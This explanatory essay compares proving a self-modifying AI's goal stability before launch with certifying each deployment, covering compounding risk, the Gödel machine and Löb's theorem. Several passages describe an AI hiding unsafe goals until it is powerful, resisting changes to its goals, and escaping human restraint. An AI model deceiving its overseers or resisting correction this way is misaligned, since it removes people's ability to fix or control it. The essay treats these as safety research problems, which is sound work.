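# One proof before launch, or a new certificate for every deployment: two ways to guarantee that an AI system is safe

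## What is proved, about what, and when

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine has a stated property. Chip designers have relied on it for decades. Some AI researchers want the same kind of assurance for AI systems that could do great harm, and they have two plans for getting it. A pre-launch proof is a single theorem, proved before anyone starts a self-improving AI, that covers everything the AI and its later versions will ever do. Per-deployment certification means proving a limited claim about one version of a system in one setting, and checking the claim again whenever the version or the setting changes.

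The pre-launch proof grew out of a requirement in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that an AI must stay benevolent even after it has improved itself far beyond human level. In later years, Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute) turned to formal proof as a way to meet that requirement. Per-deployment certification took its present form when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, combined several older lines of work on verified AI into one framework. That year the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, began paying for tools for this kind of certification.

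### What a proof about a thermostat establishes

Take a thermostat that must never let a room get hotter than 22 °C. Its program reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is 21.5 °C or below, the program may run the heater for the next minute; otherwise it keeps the heater off. Suppose the engineers also know that the heater adds at most half a degree in a minute and that the temperature never rises while the heater is off.

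Let x(t) be the temperature after t minutes. The room starts at or below 22, so x(0) ≤ 22. Suppose x(t) ≤ 22 at some minute t. If x(t) is 21.5 or lower, the heater can warm the room to at most 22 in the next minute. If x(t) is above 21.5, the heater stays off and the room gets no warmer. In both cases x(t+1) ≤ 22, so by induction the limit holds at every later minute.

Those few lines cover every possible sequence of temperatures, whereas testing the thermostat through a thousand winters would cover only those winters. The advantage also holds for real machines. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the thesis behind ARIA's programme, cites a project of the American defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by professional testers. One of the project's vehicles was a manned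 helicopter.

The proof does not rule out every failure. If afternoon sun heats the room, the second fact about the room is false and the temperature can pass 22 with the heater off. If the sensor reads a degree low, the program will run the heater in a room that is already at 22.4. The physical device on the wall may also behave differently from the program in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the underlying hardware, and cite Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows.

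The limit may also be a poor statement of what the owner wants. A thermostat that never turns the heater on satisfies it, so the theorem would still be true if the pipes froze.

None of these failures is a mistake in the proof. As AI does more of the work of finding and checking proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions around them, so people will have to audit these carefully.

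### The four parts of a certificate

The thermostat example illustrates the basic terms. A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, here that x(t) ≤ 22 at all times. A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, here the two facts about the room. The **verifier** is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It is usually software, though here a person does the check by hand.

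Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier can only handle claims about a system's inputs and outputs. For example, anyone can confirm from the code that the program never runs the heater on a reading above 21.5, but the code alone can't show that the room never gets hotter than 22, because that is a claim about an outcome.

A world model can give a range of outcomes instead of an exact prediction. If it specifies that the heater adds "at most half a degree", the proof works for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues build this into their formal definition, in which a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The probabilities express ordinary chance, and the set expresses uncertainty that nobody can assign odds to. They suggest modelling people the same way. The model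 lists everything a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

Their specification is likewise more general than a yes or no. It gives each pairing of a system with a world model a number between 0 and 1, which could be the probability that nothing bad happens, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. A system passes if the number falls in a permitted range, so "guaranteed" need not mean "certain". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes in guaranteed safety by design both systems that are sure to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

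The verifier produces a **certificate**. The idea comes from algorithms that return, along with an answer, enough extra information for a much simpler program to confirm the answer. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, wants certificates because engineers could then have a powerful but untrusted AI search for proofs, and the simple checker would reject any bad ones. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

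ARIA uses "proof certificate" for the checkable argument alone. For comparing the two plans, a fuller record is more useful, one that ties the argument to a particular system at a particular time:

> System S meets specification F under world model M for period T.

For the thermostat, S is release 1.0 of the program on one make of circuit board. F is the 22-degree limit. M consists of the two facts about the room, an accurate sensor, and a starting temperature no higher than 22. T might be one winter. ARIA's programme aims to produce certificates of much the same form, which state that if some condition A holds at time t0, then the probability of some condition B at a later time t1 lies within given bounds. Here A belongs to M, the bound on B is F, and T runs from t0 to t1.

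S has to be exact, because a regulator or customer who had no part in the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. Ammann lists providing that assurance among the problems still to solve.

The guarantee needs the time limit T, even though the induction above has no end date, because the world model M may be wrong, and the chance of this grows with time. Suppose M is wrong with probability at most ε in any one step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system with a proof of safety over n steps will then be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step is a minute and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.86% for a day, about 59% for a year, and about 0.5% for ten years. The thermostat may well run safely for a decade, but the proof gives almost no reason to expect it. Over an endless period, the lower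 bound is zero for any fixed ε above zero.

### Two ways to fill in the statement

The two plans differ in what they put in the four places.

| | Pre-launch proof | Per-deployment certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | the AI at launch and every successor | one version |
| F | one choice, for good | one choice per certificate |
| M | all surroundings | one setting |
| T | without end | a finite period |

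Let S₀ be the AI at launch, S₁ the version that S₀ builds to replace itself, S₂ the version that S₁ builds, and so on. The pre-launch claim is that every Sₙ meets F forever, in any environment it encounters. The proof is finished before anyone has seen S₁ or any later version.

If M covers all surroundings, no F about physical outcomes can be guaranteed, because in some worlds the bad outcome will happen whatever the system does. For example, no thermostat can keep a room below 22 degrees in every possible world, because some worlds have heatwaves. A specification meant to hold everywhere therefore has to be about something the system carries with it. The natural candidate is what the system is trying to achieve, which is why the pre-launch plan is mostly about goals.

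Per-deployment certification can state F in terms of rooms and temperatures, but its certificates expire. S changes if the manufacturer sends out release 1.1, M changes if the owner moves the thermostat to a glass conservatory, and T is over when winter ends. In each case the old theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the thermostat in use, so the owner needs a new certificate. If the owner decides that 22 was the wrong number, the new certificate has a new F.

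### A sovereign AI that rewrites itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "sovereign" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AIs into castes. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, and a **sovereign AI** acts in the world on its own, possibly towards very distant objectives, without waiting for human approval. The line between genie and sovereign is fine, but the genie's pauses matter for verification because they give people a chance to examine it again before the next command. A sovereign is designed to run without such pauses.

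According to the reading group's summary, even an AI that simply does an office job on its own would count as a sovereign. The example used in the following sections is more ambitious. A laboratory gives an AI a goal, starts it, and leaves it free to change its own code. In the first month it writes itself a faster planning routine. Later it replaces its memory, and later still it moves to hardware of its own design. By then it may describe the world in concepts that no longer match those the engineers used to write down the goal. The situations it may act in are just as open-ended. Yudkowsky wanted the same AI to behave well as the controller of a city's traffic and, if it ever came to that, as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system.

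**Goal stability** means that an AI system keeps the same goals through all its changes to itself. A system with a badly chosen goal can have perfect goal stability, and that would be a disaster. A pre-launch proof therefore needs a goal that is right from the start as well as an argument that the goal will last.

### A controller for one electricity grid

Generation on an electricity grid has to match consumption from one second to the next. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which in Great Britain should stay close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much. If it strays far enough, protective equipment starts to disconnect power stations and customers, which can end in a blackout.

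Human operators deal with this mainly by being cautious, keeping extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. The task is also growing. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on AI agents for the British grid, millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries will join the system over the next decade, too many for a central computer to schedule in the traditional way. Learning agents could coordinate these devices, but their lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting them.

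The grid controller in the running example is a neural network that tells the batteries and power stations on one grid, every few seconds, how much power to deliver. A certificate for it might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

- S: version 3.2 of the controller.
- F: the probability that the frequency leaves the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz is at most one in a million.
- M: a model of this grid's lines, plants and batteries, with a range for demand and a limit on how much generation can fail at once.
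- T: the next 24 hours, starting from a frequency near 50.

Ammann thinks that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network that controls a power grid may be out of reach, and puts more hope in learned certificates. The classic model for these is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. The number is zero at perfect balance, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step while the controller is running. If such a function exists, disturbances die away, as a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Finding one for a large system is hard, but checking that a proposed function falls is much easier, so the search is the part to give to an AI.

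Each time a household installs new rooftop solar panels, the real grid moves a little further from M, even though the controller hasn't changed. Dalrymple lists keeping the network models up to date as a separate task. Because the grid keeps changing, the design also includes a **runtime monitor**, which checks the running system for signs that the certificate's assumptions no longer hold.

When the monitor raises an alarm, or the 24 hours run out before a new certificate is ready, the operator cannot just switch the controller off and leave the grid uncontrolled. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car in motion. Control has to pass to a **backup controller**, a simpler system that engineers trust to bring the grid to a safe state. The switch between controllers can also go wrong, so in Ammann's description the certificate covers the main controller, the monitor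 and the backup as a single system, and all three belong in S.

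## The argument for one proof before launch

The laboratory with the sovereign AI could try to check each new version before it runs, as the grid operator does with a controller. Yudkowsky's case for a single proof begins with reasons to expect this to fail. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he rejects any safety measure that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because the measure would stop working once the AI had improved enough. He also thinks it prudent to assume that nobody can hold such an AI back by force. Making each new version wait for an inspector would require such force, unless the AI already wanted to follow the rule.

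So the protection has to lie in the AI's own goals and survive every change the AI makes to itself. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use the name "Friendly AI" for a system whose motivations are benevolent and reliably stay so while it improves itself. Keeping them benevolent is difficult because of the number of changes.

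### Small risks add up

Yudkowsky put the argument most clearly around January 2013, in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post by Kaj Sotala and a co-author that criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy. He worried about an AI with "a conditionally independent chance of goal system warping on each self-modification", meaning that each change carries its own risk, however many earlier changes have gone well.

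Let p be the chance that a single change corrupts the AI's goals. As with a world model that may be wrong at any step, the goals come through n changes intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the n changes corrupts them is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small and n is large, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on np, the expected number of corruptions. If p is one in a billion and the AI makes a billion changes, np is 1 and the chance of corruption is about 63%. If p is one in a million, np is a thousand, and the chance that the goals survive a billion changes is about one in 10⁴³⁴.

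| Chance of corruption per change | After a million changes | After a billion changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one in a million | 63% | practically certain |
| one in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| one in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky's comment refers to a billion changes, while the 2010 paper refers to a million sequential code changes. He wrote that across a billion changes "any" such probability would add up to about 1. That is too strong, as the bottom row of the table shows, but for any fixed p above zero, enough changes will make corruption almost certain. To keep the total risk of a billion changes under 1%, p has to be below about one in a hundred billion.

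Testing can't establish a failure rate that low. As a rule of thumb, statisticians need about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, which here means 300 billion trials. The trials would also have to resemble the changes that the AI will make later, when it is more capable and works in ways that nobody has seen yet. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that good results might be misleading, because an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since its makers would destroy it if they knew it was unsafe.

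### Why a long proof can be as safe as a short one

Yudkowsky's solution starts from the fact that a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, so the same program in the same state almost always does the same thing. Mathematics can therefore determine what a piece of code will do next, at least if people wrote the code with that in mind. It cannot determine outcomes in the world in the same way, as the example of the thermostat in a heatwave shows.

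The 2010 paper illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might reveal that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Similarly, the paper argues, people may be able to get strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, without any guarantee that its plans succeed. Guaranteeing success matters less, because an AI can learn from a failed plan and try another, but it can't recover this way after damaging its own goals.

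The model for the proof came from chip design. Yudkowsky (2006) described it in a draft of the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). If a chip has 155 million transistors and its maker can't patch it later, it makes sense to prove the design correct. Engineers choose the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program works out the details between them, and a much simpler program checks every line. He wrote that a proof of ten billion steps is then "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps".

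In a 2005 mailing-list message, reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that a proof's length adds no risk if its axioms are consistent: "There are no independent sources of failure." He valued proof for this reason rather than for certainty, since the axioms might turn out to be inconsistent. His claim may sound wrong to people who have tried to follow a long proof by hand.

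Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the axioms or the checking program. Then a proof that the AI's goals survive ten changes has a 1% chance of being worthless, and so does a proof that they survive a billion, because all the changes share one risk instead of each adding its own.

Roughly, the plan for the laboratory's AI is that people prove two things about S₀ before launch. The first is that it has the right goal, in the sense that its code pursues the goal they wrote down. The second is that it will change itself only when it has a proof that the new version keeps both the goal and this rule about changes. S₁ then has the same goal and the same rule, so S₂ will too, and so on by induction, as with the thermostat. People have to complete only the first proof, but it must be correct. The AI writes the later proofs, which are most of the work, after launch.

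The 2006 draft leaves the details open. It suggests only that an advanced AI might have both the inventiveness to design large changes and the ability to check them with extreme reliability. No human or program had both at the time. One of the hardest details is that S₀ has to trust the proofs of a successor at least as strong as itself, a problem MIRI later studied as "tiling agents".

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls the chip "almost perfectly" deterministic. Occasionally a stray particle or a weak circuit flips a bit in memory, and each flip is a new, independent risk of the kind that the proof was supposed to remove. Engineers can make this risk very small. If they keep three copies of each bit and use the majority value, an error rate of one in a million drops to about three in a trillion, provided that the copies fail independently.

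The other qualification is in the 2013 comment, where he says that self-modification happens on a chip "initially". The laboratory's AI later moved to hardware of its own design. A theorem about code can't show that a new physical machine runs that code faithfully, so the argument covers software rewrites better than a move to new hardware.

### When the risks stay small

The table assumes that p is the same for every change. If p instead falls quickly enough from one change to the next, the total risk can stay small for ever. Suppose the k-th change corrupts the goals with probability 0.01/2ᵏ, so the first change carries a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125%, and so on. The chance that at least one change corrupts the goals is at most the sum of these probabilities, which stays below 1% however many changes the AI makes.

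Even if each change to an AI system is less likely to corrupt it than the last, the total risk can still approach 100%. If the k-th change has a 0.01/k chance of corrupting the system, the first three chances are 1%, 0.5% and 0.33%, and they keep falling towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance that the system has been corrupted is about 19% after a billion changes, and it approaches 100% as the changes continue. The total risk stays bounded below 100% only if the sum of the individual chances is finite.

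Each version of the AI is a better engineer than the one before, so it should make fewer mistakes. But the halving schedule requires the risk to fall to about one in a hundred billion by the thirtieth change, and nobody has shown that growing skill would reduce it that fast.

The compounding argument therefore shows that a self-modifying AI needs something that either makes the risk of each successive change fall towards zero very quickly or makes all the changes share one risk, but it doesn't show that only a proof would work. Proof was the method Yudkowsky could think of. In the comment he presents his conclusion in much this way, saying of the requirements that "I haven’t yet thought of any way not to have to do them".

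The same arithmetic applies to per-deployment certification. An operator who renews the grid controller's certificate every day for ten years will issue about 3,650 of them. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 31%. Part of that risk is shared across the certificates, since the operator uses the same verifier every day and a bug in it would affect all of them. Another part is new each day, because the grid keeps changing. By this formula, a long series of certificates is no safer than a long series of self-modifications. Any difference would have to come from what people can do after a mistake.

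### Why a system would protect its goals

The proof guards against accidents. People also told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI with access to its own source code could remove its benevolent goals. He answers in the 2006 draft that being able to remove them wouldn't give the AI a reason to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. The 2010 paper makes the same argument with Gandhi as the example.

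The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro generalized the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the tendency to protect their own goals.

Suppose an AI has a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and considers replacing it with another, V. The AI predicts the future in which its later self pursues V and rates that future by U, the only standard it has when it makes the choice. A later self that pursues V will usually achieve less U than one that still pursues U, so the AI rejects the change. Omohundro's example, in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot that someone tries to alter so that it also plays checkers. The robot would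 resist because the change would mean less chess.

He allows for exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. In both cases, accepting the change serves the original goals better than refusing it.

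This argument depends on the AI knowing what a change will do. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows its effect, but he might swallow it if it were mislabeled. Yudkowsky and colleagues include this condition when they say that most utility functions should be stable if the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself. Omohundro's drive gives the AI a reason to keep its goals, and the proof is meant to let it know that it is keeping them.

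The argument also requires the AI to have something like a utility function. Sotala and his co-author point out that the designs for general AI that existed when they wrote, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems with several human-like drives and no single top-level goal. Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. If he is right, a messy system would develop a utility function on the way to becoming highly capable. His case is theoretical, though, and the system might settle on goals its makers didn't intend in the process.

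Omohundro's drive would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that a self-modifying system that maximises a constant utility function "won’t let anyone tamper with its utility function", so the proof has to come before launch. The drive also justifies using a formula that counts only the first corruption, because an AI whose goals have shifted will choose its next changes according to the new goals and has no reason to go back.

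### What the proof would leave open

The 2004 paper separates the work into three problems. The first is to ensure that a goal system keeps a "well-specified abstract invariant" (a property that stays the same through every change) as it modifies itself. A proof of goal stability would solve this problem, which Yudkowsky called relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint. The second is to choose something nice for the AI to do. The third, which he called the hard part, is to design a framework for the invariant that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

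He gives examples of how the hard part can go wrong. If the invariant is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. If programmers train an AI to make humans smile, it may cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

The paper's list of ways to exterminate humanity includes a case in which the AI's goals stay almost perfectly stable. A team has a theory that lets the AI improve itself by deduction, with near certainty that an invariant holds, but doesn't understand the subject well enough to pick one that does what they think it does.

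The 2006 draft instead divides failures into technical and philosophical ones. A technical failure occurs when the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. A philosophical failure occurs when they build the wrong thing, so that it would help nobody even if it worked. A proof that the AI's goals persist rules out some technical failures but no philosophical ones.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted an AI whose values could improve, but only in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer. They opposed a fixed list of values because an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they added that most random changes to those values would be even worse.

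*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is an attempt to describe such an AI. The AI would hold constant a procedure for working out what humanity would want under those better conditions. The results of the procedure could change, and could even replace the procedure itself. Yudkowsky says that one question started him on this path: "What if the programmers don’t get it right on the first try?" He concluded that the programmers "do not need to be perfect", although they should try to be.

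This reduces what a pre-launch proof must guarantee. The procedure could correct the programmers if they are wrong about people's values, but they still can't be very wrong about the procedure itself, because everything that follows depends on it. Yudkowsky warned that the technical challenge might be too hard, and that some of the problems he was still working on might turn out to be impossible or ill-defined.

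### Whether anyone promised perfect safety

*Creating Friendly AI* does describe a perfect AI, one that creates no risk and does the friendly thing even if all its programmers have misunderstood what that is. Yudkowsky offers this as an ideal to consider before making compromises, then sets it aside.

In the 2013 comment he denied that Friendly AI was about "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He said that following the method wouldn't make an AI completely safe, but ignoring it would make disaster certain, because the independent risks would add up.

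MIRI took the same position that year, writing that an AI with a proof of correctness "might work" and one without it "definitely won't work". Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", because so many people took it as a promise. In an addition to the article a year later, MIRI acknowledged that the misunderstanding had some basis, since Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008 without explaining what he meant. MIRI believes he meant proofs of certain facts about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI didn't expect to verify a whole general AI, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control would need a design simple enough for proofs.

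The article gives two reasons why even a finished proof would fall short of a guarantee. The formal statement of friendliness might leave out something that people care about, and the proof might contain an error. In 2007, for example, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital-signature scheme with a four-page proof of a key theorem. The proof had a flaw that nobody noticed until Hwang and colleagues showed two years later that the scheme was easy to break. A program that checks every step protects well against errors in the proof, but not against omissions in the formal statement. The claim about ten billion steps was limited to machine-checked proofs because of this protection against errors.

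### The dispute over heuristic safety

Critics could accept all of this and still think the Singularity Institute had chosen the wrong strategy. Sotala and his co-author proposed also working on heuristic safety, meaning imperfect measures for imperfect AI systems, such as ways to avoid undesirable behaviour in a messy design or tools for confining an AI before it becomes very powerful.

They would choose a strategy that "provides only a 40% promise of safety" and has a 40% chance of delivering it over one with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. If failure means no safety at all, the expected safety is 16% (0.4 × 0.4) for the first strategy and 10% for the second.

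They also argued that a team willing to use whatever works would probably build general AI before a team that had to complete a theory first. The friendliness proof might be wrong. Even a design that was perfect on paper would need compromises when programmers implemented it, so the real system would need the stopgap measures anyway. They conceded that if the first general AI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, only the pure theory would have a chance, however small. But nobody knew this would happen, and they wrote that people who give 99% for something on intuition ought to mean 70%.

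Yudkowsky disputed the 40%, not the multiplication. He replied that he had seen many people propose ideas they thought had a 40% chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. He thought the low standard was itself the problem, because people who are content with 40% never examine a design closely enough to find out why it fails. He advised critics to take one part of the problem and look for a solution they could know would work.

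By the critics' own figures, a measure that gives 40% safety beats a 10% chance of full safety as long as it has more than a 25% chance of working. So Yudkowsky needs that chance to be well below what the critics thought, though not zero. His comment offers little evidence for this apart from the compounding argument, since he doesn't go through any of the failed proposals. He also doesn't answer the argument about the race. On that point events have favoured the critics, because the leading AI companies train large neural networks and none of them began with a proof about goals.

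He agreed that other safeguards added to a proof, such as tripwires that halt the AI or a last human check on its plans, could be useful as fallbacks if they led people to abandon an unsafe approach in time. But he thought it suicidal to fix whatever problem they caught and carry on with the same design.

The compounding argument against heuristic safety is stronger the more changes an AI makes before people can examine it. Suppose that under a heuristic method, each change has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals. An AI that makes a million changes in its first week will almost certainly end up with corrupted goals. If development is slow, and the AI makes only a hundred changes in the years before a better method arrives, the chance is about 10%. Sotala and his co-author thought that such a slow start was possible, and that early AI systems might then help researchers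 work out how to make later ones safe.

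## Attempts to prove that goals survive self-modification

When Yudkowsky was drafting his plan in 2006, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described an AI that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

### The Gödel machine

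A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, the rewards and costs of events, whatever the makers know about the surroundings, and the machine's own starting code. One hardware axiom, for example, states that the register holding the position of the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps.

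The machine's goal is a utility function u, typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher tests pairs of a new program and a proof until it finds a proof that switching to the new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, and the machine then switches immediately. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert an incorrect line, so checking the finished proof is trivial.

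A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The value of waiting includes that possibility, so a proof that switching now beats waiting also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

The machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system of this kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, so some real improvements are out of reach in principle. Others have proofs that are too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried by the unprovable ones, because if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt improvements on good evidence, without proof. They accept a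 small risk each time, though, and by the compounding argument those risks add up.

The new program may replace the proof searcher too. In a short history of the field, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber adds that the best rewrite may even destroy it. Yudkowsky's plan requires every version to keep the rule about changes, while a Gödel machine keeps the rule only as long as that is good for u. The machine would need a proof that its successor does well for the rest of the machine's life, so a successor that would change itself carelessly shouldn't pass. But if the axioms are wrong about the surroundings, one false premise may lead the machine to drop its proof searcher permanently.

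### The AI checks every change

Like Schmidhuber's machine, the AI in Yudkowsky's plan has to check each change before making it, so a pre-launch proof doesn't remove the need for checks at each update. If the laboratory's AI rewrites itself a billion times, it has to produce a billion proofs. Its developers have proved in advance only that it will never skip the check or accept a bad proof.

Like the laboratory's AI, a grid operator who renews a controller's certificate checks every update, but the operator can refuse the new version or decide that the specification was wrong. The AI certifies its own new versions, and nobody can revise the goal it checks them against. It soon has to judge a successor that will check its own successors, which is hard for a purely mathematical reason.

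### Löb's theorem

MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) announced a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent makes decisions in a way that leads it to approve building very similar agents with similar goals. Each version can then build the next, and the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor.

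In the basic model, an agent has a goal G and a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. "T proves φ" means that the sentence φ can be derived from T's axioms. The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to G. The question is whether an agent S₀ can approve a successor S₁ that has the same G, T and rule.

S₁ is meant to be smarter than S₀, so S₀ can't predict what S₁ will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. S₀ has to base its trust in S₁ on general facts about how S₁ decides, and the obvious one is that S₁ acts only on proofs.

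Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a formal system T can prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. The sentence means that T's proofs of φ can be trusted. Even a sound system cannot prove every sentence of this form, because if it proved the one in which φ is "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

For the two agents, this leads to trouble in six steps.

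1. S₀ wants to build S₁. Its rule demands a proof in T that building S₁ leads to G.
2. S₀ doesn't know which action S₁ will choose. It knows that if S₁ takes some action b, then T proves "b leads to G".
3. To conclude that G will come about, S₀ has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G".
4. S₀ reasons in T, so T must prove the sentence "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". It must do so for every action b that S₁ might take.
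5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "b leads to G" for every one of those actions.
6. The actions open to S₁ include terrible ones, such as venting a reactor over a city. If T proves that these lead to G as well, a proof in T is worth nothing. If T doesn't, step 4 fails and S₀ can't approve S₁.

The Löbian obstacle is that a system S₀ can approve its successor S₁ only if S₀ can already prove that everything S₁ might do is acceptable, in which case S₀ gains nothing from S₁'s better judgement.

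If S₁ shows S₀ a finished proof, S₀ can check it line by line and reach the same conclusion in T. The difficulty lies in approving, all at once, proofs that nobody has written yet. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, makes this distinction and uses it to suggest a way out, which is to let the second agent think but not act, so that it only proves theorems for the first. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the part with the final say never gets any smarter. Weaver notes that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent has to act.

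### Successors that know less

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound without contradicting Löb's theorem. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve an agent that uses T₄, because it can prove that the second agent will act only on true conclusions.

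S₀ can then start with a system Tₙ and give S₁ the system Tₙ₋₁. But S₁ has to give S₂ a weaker system again, and after n changes the AI is down to T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. If the laboratory starts with n = 1,000,000 and the AI makes one change a second, it reaches T₀ on the twelfth day.

Starting with a stronger system doesn't help much. S₀ could use a system that combines all the Tₙ and choose n after launch, as large as it likes. But n then falls with each rewrite, so only a finite number of rewrites remain. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even if the rewrite only makes planning faster.

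### Trust without a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle. One is an endless chain of systems, each of which trusts the next. Suppose each Tₙ now assumes that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that none of the numbers from 0 to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Mathematicians expect that no such number exists. Each system can verify its own condition by checking finitely many numbers, so S₀ with T₀ can approve S₁ with T₁, which can approve S₂ with T₂, and so on without end.

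The chain avoids contradiction because the systems in it cannot prove that it never ends. Some huge number might encode a contradiction in ZFC, and from that point on the systems would include no assumptions about one another. But T₀ can prove that such a number exists. An AI using T₀ would therefore believe that a program searching for the contradiction will eventually stop, which is false if ZFC is consistent. This is a problem because the AI needs T₀ to predict what programs will do.

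Another method, which MIRI's researchers call parametric polymorphism, avoids false beliefs of this kind. In its simplest form, the engineers add a symbol κ to T that stands for an unspecified whole number, and the goal becomes "nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps". T also assumes that if κ is above zero, then whatever T proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose S₁ will act only if it has a proof that nothing goes wrong for κ steps. S₀, one step earlier, can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after S₁ takes over. If S₀'s own step is also safe, nothing goes wrong for κ steps, as its rule requires. S₁ can use the same T and the same rule, so the agents tile. T's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for, so people outside the agent can conclude that it stays safe for any number of steps, although the agent can't prove this itself.

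This version works when the goal is to avoid something. Goals that require getting something done raise a different problem, which MIRI's researchers call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, with no deadline. If it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it has no need to press it now. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so none of them ever presses the button. An agent that trusts its successors too little can't improve itself, but one that trusts them too much can fail while believing that it will succeed.

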